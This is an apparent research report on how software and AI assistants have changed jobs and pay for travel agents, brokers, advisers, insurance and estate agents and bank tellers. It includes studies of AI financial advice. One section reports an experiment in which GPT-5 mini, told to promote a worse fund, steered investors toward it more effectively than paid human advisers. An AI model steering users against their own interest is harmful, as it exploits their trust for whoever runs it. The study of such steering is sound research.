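| Financial advisers | Choosing and rebalancing funds | The client, usually a yearly percentage | Yes, fund companies sell directly to savers | +45%, 2010 to 2025 | 1.9 times in 2010, 2.1 times in 2025 | Planning, and keeping in touch with richer clients |
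| Insurance agents | Comparing prices of simple policies | The insurer | Yes, but someone has to persuade customers to buy | +50%, 2002 to 2025 | 1.4 times in 2010, 1.2 times in 2025 | Persuading people, complicated cover |
| Estate agents | Finding homes for sale | The home seller, for both agents | Yes, but only 6% did in 2024 | +88%, 2000 to 2026 | Down about 13% since 2019 | Pricing, viewings, negotiation, contracts |

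The periods and counts differ because no single source covers all five occupations. The jobs figure for estate agents counts members of their trade body, many of whom sell few homes. Their pay figure compares employed agents with the typical occupation. The number of stockbroking jobs within securities firms has barely changed since 2002.

Of the five occupations, only travel agents clearly declined, so anything unique to them will seem to explain the decline. Comparisons within an occupation are more useful, such as airlines with cruise lines for travel agents, or Britain with the United States for insurance.

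### Could the sellers stop paying?

Travel agents earned most of their income from a few airlines, which had other ways to reach passengers. When most of those airlines stopped paying base commission, every agency in the country lost that income at once. No other occupation in the table depended on so few payers. Stockbrokers and financial advisers charged their own clients, who could only leave one at a time. Home sellers could not act together either, and a seller who offered the buyer's agent less risked a slower sale.

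Cruise lines and insurers, like airlines, could sell directly, but they mostly kept paying agents commission. The difference seems to be whether the customer would have bought anyway. Someone who has to be in Chicago on Tuesday will fly without an agent's encouragement, and Delta lost no agency business when it capped commissions in 1995. A couple considering a cruise could spend the money on something else, such as a new kitchen, and may need an agent to persuade them. Airlines were paying agents mainly to take orders, which a website could do, while cruise lines were also paying for persuasion.

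The British car insurance market supports this. Drivers have to buy cover, so insurers could replace brokers with phone lines, websites and comparison sites. American life insurance, which nobody has to buy, was still sold almost entirely through agents in the 1990s. The comparison is rough because both the products and the countries differ.

Britain's ban on commission for investment advice is a less clear example, because the number of advisers fell before the ban began and advisers also faced harder exams.

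Even for travel agents, commission cuts cannot explain the whole decline, since Southwest's passengers moved online while the airline was still paying agents commission. The cuts probably made the decline much faster.

### Simple and frequent purchases

Customers tended to take over work they could practise. They could learn to use a booking site by buying a cheap flight, but had no similar way to learn to sell a house. Simple return flights moved online early, while complicated business trips stayed with agents even though business travellers fly often.

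How simple or frequent a task is turns out to be a poor guide to how many jobs are lost when it is automated. Buying shares is simpler than booking a holiday, and an active investor may do it ten times a month, yet stockbrokers did not lose more jobs than travel agents. They lost the trades, but the big firms moved their clients to a yearly fee, and their brokers became advisers.

Travel agents tried something similar when they began charging service fees, but with much less success. Brokers had another service to sell to the same customers, at least to the rich ones. A broker with one client who had $1 million and paid 1% a year brought in $10,000. The average fee for issuing an air ticket in 2000 was $13, so an agent would have had to issue about 770 tickets to collect as much in fees. Savings also need looking after all year, whereas most travellers need nothing from an agent between trips.

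### Licences and control of information

Licensing alone does not seem to explain which occupations grew. American insurance agents and estate agents need a state licence, and both occupations grew, while a new travel agent can start by signing up with a host agency. But licensing did not prevent software from taking over the search, and it does not oblige anyone to hire an agent. English estate agents need no licence, and most sellers still use an agent.

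Who controlled the information mattered more. Travel agents had screens that passengers lacked, but the fares and seats on those screens belonged to the airlines, which could publish them elsewhere. Estate agents gather the listings themselves, so a property portal that drove agents out of business would have to find another way to collect details of every home for sale.

When intermediaries lost control of prices or information, their fees usually fell before their numbers did. The New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions protected brokers from cheaper rivals until 1975. The price of a trade then fell for 44 years, but Merrill Lynch employed more advisers in 2000 than in 1997. American estate agents could be more vulnerable to job losses, because their commission rate has hardly fallen and so many of them share the total commission income that a cut would push some out of the occupation.

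### Growth in demand

If software halves the work needed for each sale, the number of workers stays the same only if sales double. Whether sales double depends partly on how much more people buy when the price falls. Economists call demand "elastic" if sales rise by a larger proportion than the price falls.

In the 19th century, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers increased, according to Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016). Because each yard needed only 2% of the earlier labour, output had to grow fifty-fold just to keep the same number of weavers at work, and it grew by more than that. Cloth had been expensive, and people bought much more of it once the price fell.

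Machines also made farmers far more productive, but farm employment shrank because people can eat only so much. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) describes how agriculture's share of American workers fell from about 40% at the start of the 20th century to less than 2% today.

Growing demand helps an intermediary only if the new customers still need one. It probably helped insurance agents and financial advisers. Americans also bought more flights and made far more share trades, but this did little for travel agents and stockbrokers because customers made the extra purchases online.

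Cheaper flights or trades therefore did not have the same effect as cheaper cloth. Bessen distinguishes automation, in which a machine reduces the labour a job needs, from self-service, which moves the work to the customer. At an airport ticket kiosk, the passenger does what the airline's staff used to do, and the total amount of work may even increase. Someone who spends an evening comparing flights is doing an agent's job unpaid. Self-service did not make agents more productive, so it did not let them cut their prices to win customers.

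The number of retail sales workers in the United States also declined, falling by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, even though the economy added more than 19 million jobs. Since 2015, the online share of retail sales has risen from 7% to 15.6%. Deming and colleagues think better online selling is the likely reason for the decline, but call the evidence only suggestive. Online shopping also created jobs for delivery drivers and people who pack orders.

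### Bank tellers and the cash machine

People often cite bank tellers as proof that automation need not destroy jobs, which makes them a useful check on the argument about demand. American banks installed the first cash machines in the 1970s and rapidly added more from the mid-1990s. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in the average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, according to *Tellers, toil and technology* (Bessen, 2015). Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose 43%. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers and selling them other products.

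The growth in urban branches did not quite offset the drop in tellers per branch. With 13 tellers in each branch instead of 20, banks needed 54% more branches to keep the same number of tellers. With 43% more, the number of urban tellers would have fallen by about 7%. Bessen's count for the whole country shows no fall, so something other than new urban branches must have made up the difference. In the 2016 paper, Bessen reports that the number of tellers, measured as full-time jobs, had grown by 2% a year since 2000, much faster than the workforce.

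But the number of teller jobs has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, and the number of job advertisements by almost two thirds, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13% fall by 2035. It attributes the decline to online banking, which has reduced the number of branches and visits. The median teller earned $43,030 in 2025, or 84% of the median for all employees.

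The cash machine took over one task at the counter, but customers still had to visit the branch for the rest. With a phone they could pay in a cheque or move money at home, so fewer had a reason to visit. Oks (2026) attributes the decline in teller jobs to the phone in the essay *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*.

Jiang, Yu and Zhang provide better evidence by using the spread of 3G mobile networks, which made banking by phone practical. They found that digital banking led banks to lend over a wider area but shrink their branch networks. It also reduced the share of young people without a bank account but raised that share among the elderly. A similar local test found no sign that online shopping closed travel agencies, so the evidence that customers' own technology took business away is clearer for bank branches. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond names the profitability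 of deposits as the main reason banks close branches. This is compatible with phones playing a role, because the Richmond Fed counts technology adoption among the things that affect profitability.

Teller employment held up for about 40 years after the first cash machines, and then a different technology eliminated many of the jobs. Stable employment after one wave of automation is therefore weak evidence that an occupation will survive the next.

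### Which tasks disappear

Demand affects how many people an occupation employs, but it does not explain why pay rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks when computers took over much of the work in both jobs. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) tries to explain jobs and pay together.

Their theory treats a job as a bundle of tasks. A worker has to do all the tasks in the bundle that machines don't. Anyone who can do a hard task can also do an easier one, so the hardest remaining task determines who can take the job. People with rarer skills earn more.

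Suppose a job consists of five equally long tasks, with difficulty scores of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. A thousand workers have abilities spread evenly between 0 and 10, so 200 of them can do the hardest task. The table shows what happens if software takes over the easy tasks or the hard ones.

| Situation | Tasks left | Average difficulty | Workers able to do the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 | 4 | 200 |
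| Software takes the three easy tasks | 6, 8 | 7 | 200 |
| Software takes the two hard tasks | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 700 |

If the hard tasks are automated, another 500 people can do the job. Some of them enter, so employment rises and pay falls. If the easy tasks are automated, the same 200 people can spend the whole day on work that nobody else can do. Each can serve two and a half times as many customers, and their pay rises.

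In the formal model, employment in that second kind of job stays the same and falls only relative to jobs that have become easier to enter. This assumes that demand is elastic. If customers wanted no more than before, 80 people could do the work of 200. Autor and Thompson accept that satisfied demand, which also explains the loss of farm jobs, is a plausible alternative explanation for falling employment.

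Accounting clerks and inventory clerks are the main example. Computers took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping, which mostly required little expertise, and left them with more problem-solving. Computers also took over inventory clerks' tasks such as calculating prices, and left them with counting, weighing and stocking shelves. Pay in the table is the hourly average, adjusted for inflation.

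| Occupation | Measure | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks | Hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | Jobs | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks | Hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Average pay for all workers rose by roughly a quarter over those years. Relative to other workers' pay, accounting clerks' pay therefore rose only about a tenth, while inventory clerks' pay fell about 30%.

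### Measuring expertise from job descriptions

To test the theory on more than two occupations, Autor and Thompson scored the difficulty of thousands of tasks using the words in official job descriptions. Specialists develop words for things that other people rarely discuss, so a rare word that appears mostly in one field suggests expertise. For example, "elasticity" usually appears in writing about economics, whereas "pernicious" is also rare but appears in writing about almost anything.

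The method misjudges some words and occupations. "Mop" is rare in print and would otherwise count as an expert word, so the researchers corrected their scores with a list of words that ten-year-olds know. Managers score too low because their job descriptions use vague, ordinary phrases such as "prepare plans". The scores are still a reasonable guide to pay. In 2018, occupations that scored one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher paid about 36% more.

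The researchers then compared the tasks listed in 1977 with those listed in 2018 for 303 occupations. The two lists rarely used the same wording, so they used software to match tasks by meaning and identify which had disappeared and which were new. When an occupation's expertise score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade, its pay rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, relative to other occupations.

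The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations whose list of tasks grew by 10% had about 3% higher pay and 14% more jobs. So losing inexpert tasks pushes an occupation's pay up because the remaining work is harder, and down because there are fewer tasks.

These are correlations, and something else might have changed both pay and job descriptions. The researchers therefore used the fact that computers mainly replace routine tasks, which made up about half of all tasks in 1977 but two thirds of those that disappeared. For each occupation, they calculated how its expertise score would change if it lost all its routine tasks. Pay later fell in the occupations predicted to need less expertise and rose in those predicted to need more.

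The evidence on jobs is weaker. In the routine-task test, the predicted effect on employment appeared only after the researchers dropped four occupations that had lost most of their workers, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. The theory assumes that every job keeps some tasks that only people can do, and these four may not have kept any. That is a reasonable ground for treating them separately, but it means the theory works best for occupations that survive. The test also left out bank tellers, whose listed tasks were all routine.

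Autor and Thompson could not establish how much of the change in pay went to people who stayed in an occupation and how much came from changes in who did the work, so selection could account for some of their results. Changes in expertise scores explain only about 2% to 4% of the differences between occupations in pay and job growth. The theory describes a real average tendency but is not precise enough to predict what happens to a single occupation.

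### Was looking up fares an expert task?

Whether the theory fits travel agents depends on whether looking up a fare in 1990 was expert work. If it was, online booking should have made the job easier to enter, leading to more agents and lower pay. Thompson gives taxi driving as an example of this in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Drivers used to need a detailed knowledge of local streets, but satellite navigation made that unnecessary, so there are now many more drivers and they earn less. If looking up fares was inexpert work, automating it should have led to fewer agents and higher pay.

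Travel agents used reservation terminals that most passengers could not have operated. But within a few years of the first airline websites, millions of people were finding their own flights. The websites were easier to use than the terminals, so part of the agents' skill had been in operating a system that was hard to use.

The official numbers fit better, though not perfectly, with the view that automation took over travel agents' less expert work. That view predicts fewer jobs and higher pay. Payroll jobs fell by 56%, but pay hardly moved compared with other workers' pay. Autor and Thompson's theory also includes a separate effect from the number of tasks lost. This could explain why pay didn't rise, since agents lost a large part of their work as well as the easiest part. But with both effects included, the theory is consistent with pay rising, falling or staying the same.

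The evidence on newcomers better fits the explanation that automation took over expert tasks. Nearly all the agents on the platform Fora are new to the work, which suggests that it has become easier to start selling trips. The occupation may have split into specialists and part-time beginners. Bessen found that pay gaps within an occupation tend to be wider where workers use computers more, and suggested that only some workers find it worthwhile to learn the new skills. Among employed agents, pay near the top did grow faster than pay in the middle between 2000 and 2020.

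Skill may also leave much of the change unexplained. In 1990 even a clever passenger could not search the airlines' systems from home. Travel agents were selling access as well as knowledge, and the theory doesn't account for access. Once passengers could search for themselves, agents could lose customers even if their job became no easier or harder.

Placing a trade for a customer probably took little expertise, since discount brokers had salaried staff take orders by phone. If so, the theory predicts that the number of stockbrokers would fall and their pay would rise. Securities firms fit this prediction only partly, because average pay rose but the number of agents stayed flat. However, many of those agents are investment bankers and traders, whose work had little to do with small investors.

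Choosing shares and funds is a better candidate for the expert part of the job. If software took that over, the theory predicts that more people would do the job for lower pay. Many brokers became financial advisers and left the choice of investments to standard portfolios. The number of advisers did rise, but so did their pay, contrary to the prediction. Advisers had also taken on other expert tasks, such as tax and retirement planning, and Autor and Thompson find that adding such tasks raises pay. Rising share prices could also explain the increase in pay without any change in expertise.

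The move from one occupation to the other also makes it harder to count how many jobs were lost. Bessen describes a similar change in publishing, where designers began laying out pages on their own computers. The number of typesetters fell and the number of graphic designers grew. A count of typesetters alone would have missed the new design jobs.

Insurance and estate agents have become more numerous and have lost ground on pay, as the theory predicts when software takes over expert work. An estate agent's knowledge of which homes were for sale resembles a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets. But property portals did not make the licensing exam easier, and long before they existed, people crowded into the occupation whenever house prices rose. The recent weakness in pay also coincides with a slump in home sales.

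### What happened to the people who left

Pay figures for an occupation leave out people who have left it. Little is known about where American travel agents went, but *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2023), by Per-Anders Edin, Tiernan Evans and colleagues, used government records to follow Swedish workers for almost three decades. It compared people whose occupations later shrank with similar people whose occupations did not. It also used old employment forecasts to identify unexpected declines, because workers who see a decline coming may leave early or never enter the occupation.

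Between 1986 and 2013, workers in the declining occupations earned about 2% to 5% less in total than the comparison group, or roughly 7 to 17 months of average pay over the 28 years. Part of the loss came from time out of work or in retraining. The average loss is fairly small, probably because occupations usually shrink slowly, and many people can stay until they retire or move to another job at a time that suits them. Thompson similarly points out that employers can often reduce a workforce by not replacing people who leave.

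The losses were considerably larger for people who started among the lowest earners in their occupation. An occupation's average pay can therefore rise because the people who lost most have left it.

The Swedish results may understate what American intermediaries lost. Sweden has more generous unemployment benefits and retraining than the United States, and its declining occupations shrank over a period of years. Many American travel agencies closed during the travel slump of 2001 and 2002, so their staff were looking for work when few other agencies were hiring.

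## AI assistants as advisers: use, quality and effects so far

Booking sites, trading apps and property portals found options and carried out transactions, but they gave little advice. AI assistants do advise, and some can now also place orders. About half of American and British adults say they use one for guidance about money. In experiments the advice is usually sensible on the basics, often too cautious, and easily biased by whoever runs the assistant. Most of those experiments concern investing, so much less is known about the quality of AI advice on travel, insurance or homes. There is little sign yet of an effect on advisers' jobs or pay.

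### What an assistant does that a website did not

Unlike a booking site, an assistant accepts a request in ordinary words, including details such as a grandmother who walks slowly. It can ask for missing information, compare options from several sellers and explain its recommendation. An executive quoted by Aviation Week called this "a really new capability that is extremely appealing" and thought airlines were unlikely to match it on their own.

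Marketplace's *What role will AI play in travel and hospitality?* (2026) describes Sam Bishop-Hanna, a data analyst near Boston who plans her family's trips. She now uses ChatGPT and Claude to map out big trips and suggest hotels for short ones. The assistants replaced evenings she had spent planning on websites, so no travel agent lost a client. Much of the early use of AI for advice is probably like this, because customers were already doing most of the simple work themselves.

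An AI agent is an AI assistant that also acts for the user, for instance by booking or buying. Consumers are turning to agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots to find deals and make purchases, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026).

### A trip to Lisbon, booked by an AI agent

Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026. It is free for most uses, and people can message it in its own app or WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes how it works in enough detail to follow the Boston family's request for an August trip to Lisbon.

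The family types the request as if writing to a person. Muse keeps details mentioned only once, so the grandmother's slow walking should count against a tight connection even if it came up weeks earlier. Muse then opens a browser on a cloud computer that serves only this user, searches, and fills in the forms. Sentinel, a second program on the same machine, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. The work continues after the family closes the app, and Muse asks for approval before it buys anything. It can pay through Link, a service run by the payments company Stripe, which creates a single-use card number and keeps the real one hidden.

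That covers finding, recommending and buying, three of the four things a travel agent sold. The fourth, taking responsibility when something goes wrong, is mostly missing. Link's protections cover damaged or lost items, price drops and returns, but don't help a traveller stranded by a missed connection. Meta's announcement gives no figures on how often Muse picks a suitable trip or makes a wrong booking.

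Since November 2026, if the best itinerary is a United flight through Newark, Muse has had to stop at the checkout and leave the family to finish the booking.

### Why United blocked AI agents and Southwest joined ChatGPT

Southwest Airlines (2026) launched a ChatGPT plugin on October 6 that lets people look for its flights inside the chat. The airline calls this the first step towards AI booking, and wants to reach customers earlier, while they are still deciding where to go. Five weeks later, United announced that it would block unauthorized personal AI agents on its website and app and through travel agencies (United Airlines, *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026). Travellers can still use AI to search and compare, but a human has to complete checkout and check-in, according to Corry (2026) in *United Airlines bans third-party AI bots from booking flights*, which describes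 United as the first major US carrier with such a policy.

United cites security and legal reasons. A traveller who gives an AI agent a password exposes personal data, and the agent might buy the wrong ticket or spend the traveller's miles. At check-in, a human has to confirm that the bags contain no explosives or other banned items.

These problems are real, but they don't explain the whole policy. The check-in rule doesn't justify stopping an AI agent from buying a ticket, and a traveller can book through a travel agency without a United password. Airlines also have a commercial motive. Aviation Week points out that they could lose influence over prices, extras and loyalty if AI agents come to control shopping and booking. A traveller on United's own site sees offers for a better seat, a checked bag and a credit card. An AI agent told to find the cheapest suitable trip would skip these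 offers, and would book with another airline if that saved $10.

A plugin carries less of that risk because it shows one airline's flights and directs customers to that airline. Airlines have depended on other companies' screens before, and had to pay booking fees to Sabre and Apollo as a result. United's ban applies only to "unauthorized" AI agents, so United can admit some later on its own terms.

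Other sellers have mostly chosen the plugin route. Companies that earn their money from introductions have good reason to appear wherever customers are looking. In October 2025, Expedia, Booking.com and the property portal Zillow were among the first companies with apps inside ChatGPT. The American comparison site Insurify followed with car insurance quotes in early 2026. A buyer who likes a home in Zillow's ChatGPT app still goes to the portal, and usually to a human agent, to arrange a visit.

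Banks and brokers tend to build their own assistants. The trading app Robinhood announced one called Cortex in 2025. According to *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), Bank of America's assistant, Erica, had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025, but it gives prepared answers and does not use a large language model.

### Nine AI models against 190 professional advisers

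Ylva Baeckström and Roman Matkovskyy made one of the most direct comparisons between language models and professional advisers. They described ten fictional wealthy clients to 190 advisers and nine language models, and asked each to choose one of seven portfolios, ranging from very safe to very risky, for every client. The advisers worked in private banking in Western Europe and answered in late 2019 and early 2020, according to an early draft (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025, *Financial advice behavior*).

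Most of the models picked safer portfolios than the advisers did. The table shows what £100,000 would become after 20 years, based on the results of King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026).

| Who chose the portfolio | Yearly fee | Value after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Human advisers, on average | None | £230,700 |
| Human advisers, on average | 1% | £190,300 |
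| The most cautious AI set-up | None | £189,100 |

Before fees, the client does far better with the human adviser's portfolio. A 1% fee removes almost all of that advantage, and the client would do better with a model that recommended only slightly more risk than the lowest-risk model. The fee also covers other services, such as phone calls that keep clients from selling in a bad year.

The advisers and the models made different mistakes. Advisers tended to project their own taste for risk onto their clients. Most of the models bunched clients in cautious portfolios and responded less to differences between clients. But the results varied a lot by model. Some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did, and one version of GPT-5.2 spread its choices across the portfolios much as the advisers had.

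The shortfall depends on assumed returns for each portfolio and on treating the advisers' average choice as the standard. There is no known right answer for a fictional client, and some of the cautious choices may have suited a nervous client. These advisers managed an average of $16 million per client, so the study doesn't show how AI compares with an adviser at a local bank branch.

### Following an AI's advice for a lifetime

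A single recommendation matters less than the habits that build up over 40 years, which *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) simulated. The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an AI, one describing their finances, one asking about spending and saving, and one asking about investing. After removing answers that were too vague or looked AI-written, the researchers had 952 people left.

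The researchers then simulated people's working lives and retirements, with pay rises, layoffs and market swings based on American data. At each age they matched a simulated person to a real message from someone of similar age, income and job status. They replaced the figures in the message with the simulated person's and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second AI model turned the reply into amounts to save and invest, which the simulated person followed for the year.

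The basics were good. Almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas many of the real respondents had little at any age. Nearly everyone in the simulation owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, and kept a smaller proportion of their money in shares after 45. A newer GPT model and one of Google's models gave similar results.

The assistants' advice was worse on the finer points. It relied on round numbers and simple rules, such as withdrawing a fixed share of savings each year in retirement. After a layoff, it recommended sharp spending cuts even when the person had enough savings to avoid them. It also did not rebalance portfolios as prices moved, which robo-advisers have done automatically since they began.

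The quality of the advice also depended on the question. Simulated people who used messages written by men, by the financially literate, or by those who had already asked an AI about money were about 5% richer at 60 than those who used other people's messages, a difference of $20,000 on savings of $400,000. To see why men got different investment advice, the researchers took messages that didn't reveal the writer's sex and added a line such as "I am a man." About two thirds of the gap in recommended share funds came from what men and women wrote, and the rest came from the added line alone.

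When the researchers wrote a more detailed message themselves, the advice on spending improved, though portfolios still drifted. A good human adviser would ask for the missing details. But the study did not include human advisers for comparison, and the assistant answered each question with no memory of earlier ones. Assistants with a memory may do better.

### Clients who change their minds or want two things at once

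Advisers usually ask how much risk a client is willing to take, but the answer often changes. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) report in *Same Person, Different Advice* that 41% of households in a national American survey gave a different answer two years later. They showed seven AI models the profiles of 800 real households and changed only that answer. Most of the models relied on it as heavily as they did when told it was very reliable. The same household could therefore get quite different advice depending on the day it was asked. Asking three more questions about money made the advice from some models vary less. The study did not test human advisers, who may be just as easily swayed.

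*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advisers in live conversations with 64 people. The AI often matched human advisers at finding out what people wanted, but struggled when their wishes conflicted, such as wanting both high growth and no losses. Users did not notice bad advice, and were more satisfied with an AI that had an outgoing personality even though its advice was worse. The group was small, and the models are now old, so newer ones may handle conflicting wishes better. People's inability to judge the advice is likely to last longer, since stockbrokers' clients could not judge it in 1975 either.

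### An AI that is paid to sell

Commissions led Indian insurance agents to recommend the wrong policy most of the time. In a 2026 experiment with 3,700 participants, Greubel and colleagues tested whether an AI could steer people in the same way. Participants playing investors chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees.

People had to choose between two funds. The first took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, and the second took 6 units and 3%. Before any growth, a payment of 50 units left 43.7 in the first fund and 42.7 in the second, while a payment of 100 left 89.2 in the first and 91.2 in the second. The right choice didn't depend on the market, but finding it took some arithmetic. Without advice, 64% of people chose correctly.

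The others could chat with an adviser, human or AI, randomly assigned to promote either the better or the worse fund. The AI was GPT-5 mini, presented to some investors as neutral and to others as their bank's AI. The human advisers earned a £2.50 bonus if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. The table shows how many investors picked the better fund.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
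|---|---|---|
| AI, presented as neutral | 87% | 34% |
| AI, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Human on a bonus | 80% | 49% |

The AI had more influence in both directions. When asked a neutral question, the same model identified the better fund 99% of the time, so the bad advice came from its instructions. Warning investors that the bank could profit from their choice made no difference, much as disclosure had done little in India.

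Most of the human advisers were ordinary members of the public. In a smaller test, professional financial advisers narrowed the gap but did not close it. The stakes were also tiny, because picking the worse fund typically cost an investor less than ten pence. People might check more carefully with their own savings, although many real investors pay needlessly high fees for years.

People also judge advice by its wording. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) reports an experiment in which 285 American adults judged the same recommendations written in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community. They preferred the expert's style even without a label naming the source. An AI can be told to write like an expert, so this preference offers human advisers little protection.

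### Who asks an AI and who still pays a person

Choukhmane and colleagues estimate that about half of adults use AI for financial guidance, based on 2025 surveys by Lloyds Banking Group and J.D. Power. Among 836 British investors in a 2026 survey by Opinium, 54% had used AI to find investment information and 43% said they would use it to decide where to invest. Younger people use it more. *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026), an article from Gies Business at the University of Illinois, cites an Experian survey in which 67% of Generation Z and 62% of millennials relied on ChatGPT for advice.

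Far fewer people pay a human adviser. Baeckström and Matkovskyy cite surveys in which 10% of British and 27% of American adults used a financial adviser, compared with 70% to 80% of dollar millionaires. If half of American adults ask an AI about money, then at least 23% of all American adults do so without having an adviser, since only 27% have one. This figure is rough because the surveys used different questions, but it suggests that many AI users are people whom advisers had never served, as was true of Wealthfront's small savers.

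None of these surveys measures how many people dropped an adviser because of AI. Someone who once asked ChatGPT what an index fund is counts as a user, and so does someone who follows its advice every month.

STRAT7's *Consumers rate AI higher than their financial advisor* (2026) reports that 76% were satisfied with ChatGPT's financial advice and 72% with paid advisers, but that only 53% trusted ChatGPT. STRAT7 is a market research firm that presents this gap as a business opportunity. The four-point difference in satisfaction is small, and satisfaction is a poor measure of the quality of advice if people like an outgoing AI that advises them badly.

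Some clients use both human advisers and AI. Advisers may react badly when clients check their advice with an AI, which could weaken the advisers' motivation and the relationship, according to InvestmentNews' *Advisors risk damaging trust when clients turn to AI for validation* (2026). That would be a poor response, because a second opinion is a cheap way to guard against a biased first one, as it was for buyers of Indian life insurance.

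### Who may advise, and who pays for a mistake

In the United States, anyone who regularly gives paid advice about securities generally has to register under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and act in the client's interest. Robo-advisers register like human ones. The Supreme Court decided in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that a newsletter offering only impersonal advice did not have to register. A general AI assistant fits neither case neatly, because its answers are personal but few users pay for it to get investment advice.

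British law requires firms to have authorization before they advise people on particular investments. Clients of an authorized firm can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free alternative to the courts, but someone who followed a general chatbot's suggestion usually can't. American states license the people and firms that arrange insurance and property sales. That gives companies a legal as well as a commercial reason to end a chat by passing the customer to a licensed seller.

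Liability depends largely on who runs the AI. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that passengers could claim the bereavement discount after the trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it applies the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for what it tells customers on its own website. A licensed adviser who passes on an AI's bad recommendation is also responsible for it.

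Users of an independent assistant have less protection. OpenAI tells users in its terms not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice, and since October 2025 its rules have barred tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is involved.

If an AI agent buys the wrong thing, its user will probably be bound by the purchase. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no human reviewed what it did. The user could ask the seller for a refund or try to claim against the AI company. Muse asks for approval before each purchase, which makes surprises less likely but also makes it harder for users to argue later that the mistake wasn't theirs.

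Customers therefore have the best legal claim when a seller runs the AI, but sellers also have the strongest reason to bias its advice. An independent assistant may give more neutral advice, but customers bear most of the loss if that advice is wrong.

### Jobs and pay since 2022

The clearest sign that AI has affected jobs since ChatGPT became public in November 2022 is among young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A job is exposed if AI can do many of its tasks. They did not find large losses across the whole workforce. Such a gap can open without layoffs if employers hire fewer beginners and keep their experienced staff.

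Research from other countries also finds little effect on total jobs, but the studies disagree about young workers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs that AI barely touches, which suggests that a weak job market is at least part of the cause.

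All three studies cover broad groups of occupations, so they give only indirect evidence about intermediaries. A shortage of beginners' jobs would matter most in insurers' call centres and in trainee posts at brokerage and advisory firms, because these employers hire young people to do simple work while they learn. The same three American researchers based their first study, in 2025, on records from the payroll company ADP, which leave out the self-employed. That group includes more than half of estate agents and most of the newcomers selling trips through host agencies. An estate agent with no sales this year because buyers are asking ChatGPT would not be counted as a lost job.

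Official counts for these occupations show no common pattern. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of insurance agents rose slightly, while the counts for travel agencies and financial advisers fell. The employer survey is too slow to show any sudden change in 2025 yet.

Pay has not moved much either. Median pay rose about 3% between 2024 and 2025 for both financial advisers and insurance agents, almost exactly as much as for all employees. Pay for employed estate agents fell, but the slump in home sales is enough to explain the drop without AI.

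## Arguments over whether AI will repeat the pattern

Earlier software mostly took over simple requests, and people kept the complicated work and the clients who would pay for it. Some economists and forecasters expect AI to stop at roughly the same point. Others expect it to take the complicated work as well, or to let less skilled people do that work for less money. They also disagree about how soon AI will take over tasks.

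### The case that people will keep the hard work

Suppose a travel agency gets 100 requests a week. Eighty are simple and take 15 minutes each. The other 20 are complicated, such as a three-country honeymoon, a trip for a family group with mixed budgets or a sudden trip home for a funeral, and take two hours each. If customers take the simple requests to an AI assistant, the agency loses 80% of its requests but only 20 of its 60 hours of work.

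Customers have good reasons to bring such requests to a person. Mistakes cost more, and people often don't know what to ask. Customers can also make a licensed adviser pay for bad advice, but they have little claim against an independent AI assistant. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects travellers to keep relying on agents for personal recommendations and for help when a trip goes wrong.

This argument is good evidence that some work will remain, but it does little to show how much. Travel agents kept the complicated trips after 2000 and still lost almost half their payroll jobs by 2011. AI can also reduce the time an agent spends on a complicated request without handling all of it. If an AI assistant drafts the itineraries and checks the visa rules, so that each of the 20 hard requests takes one hour instead of two, the agency has 20 hours of work left out of the original 60.

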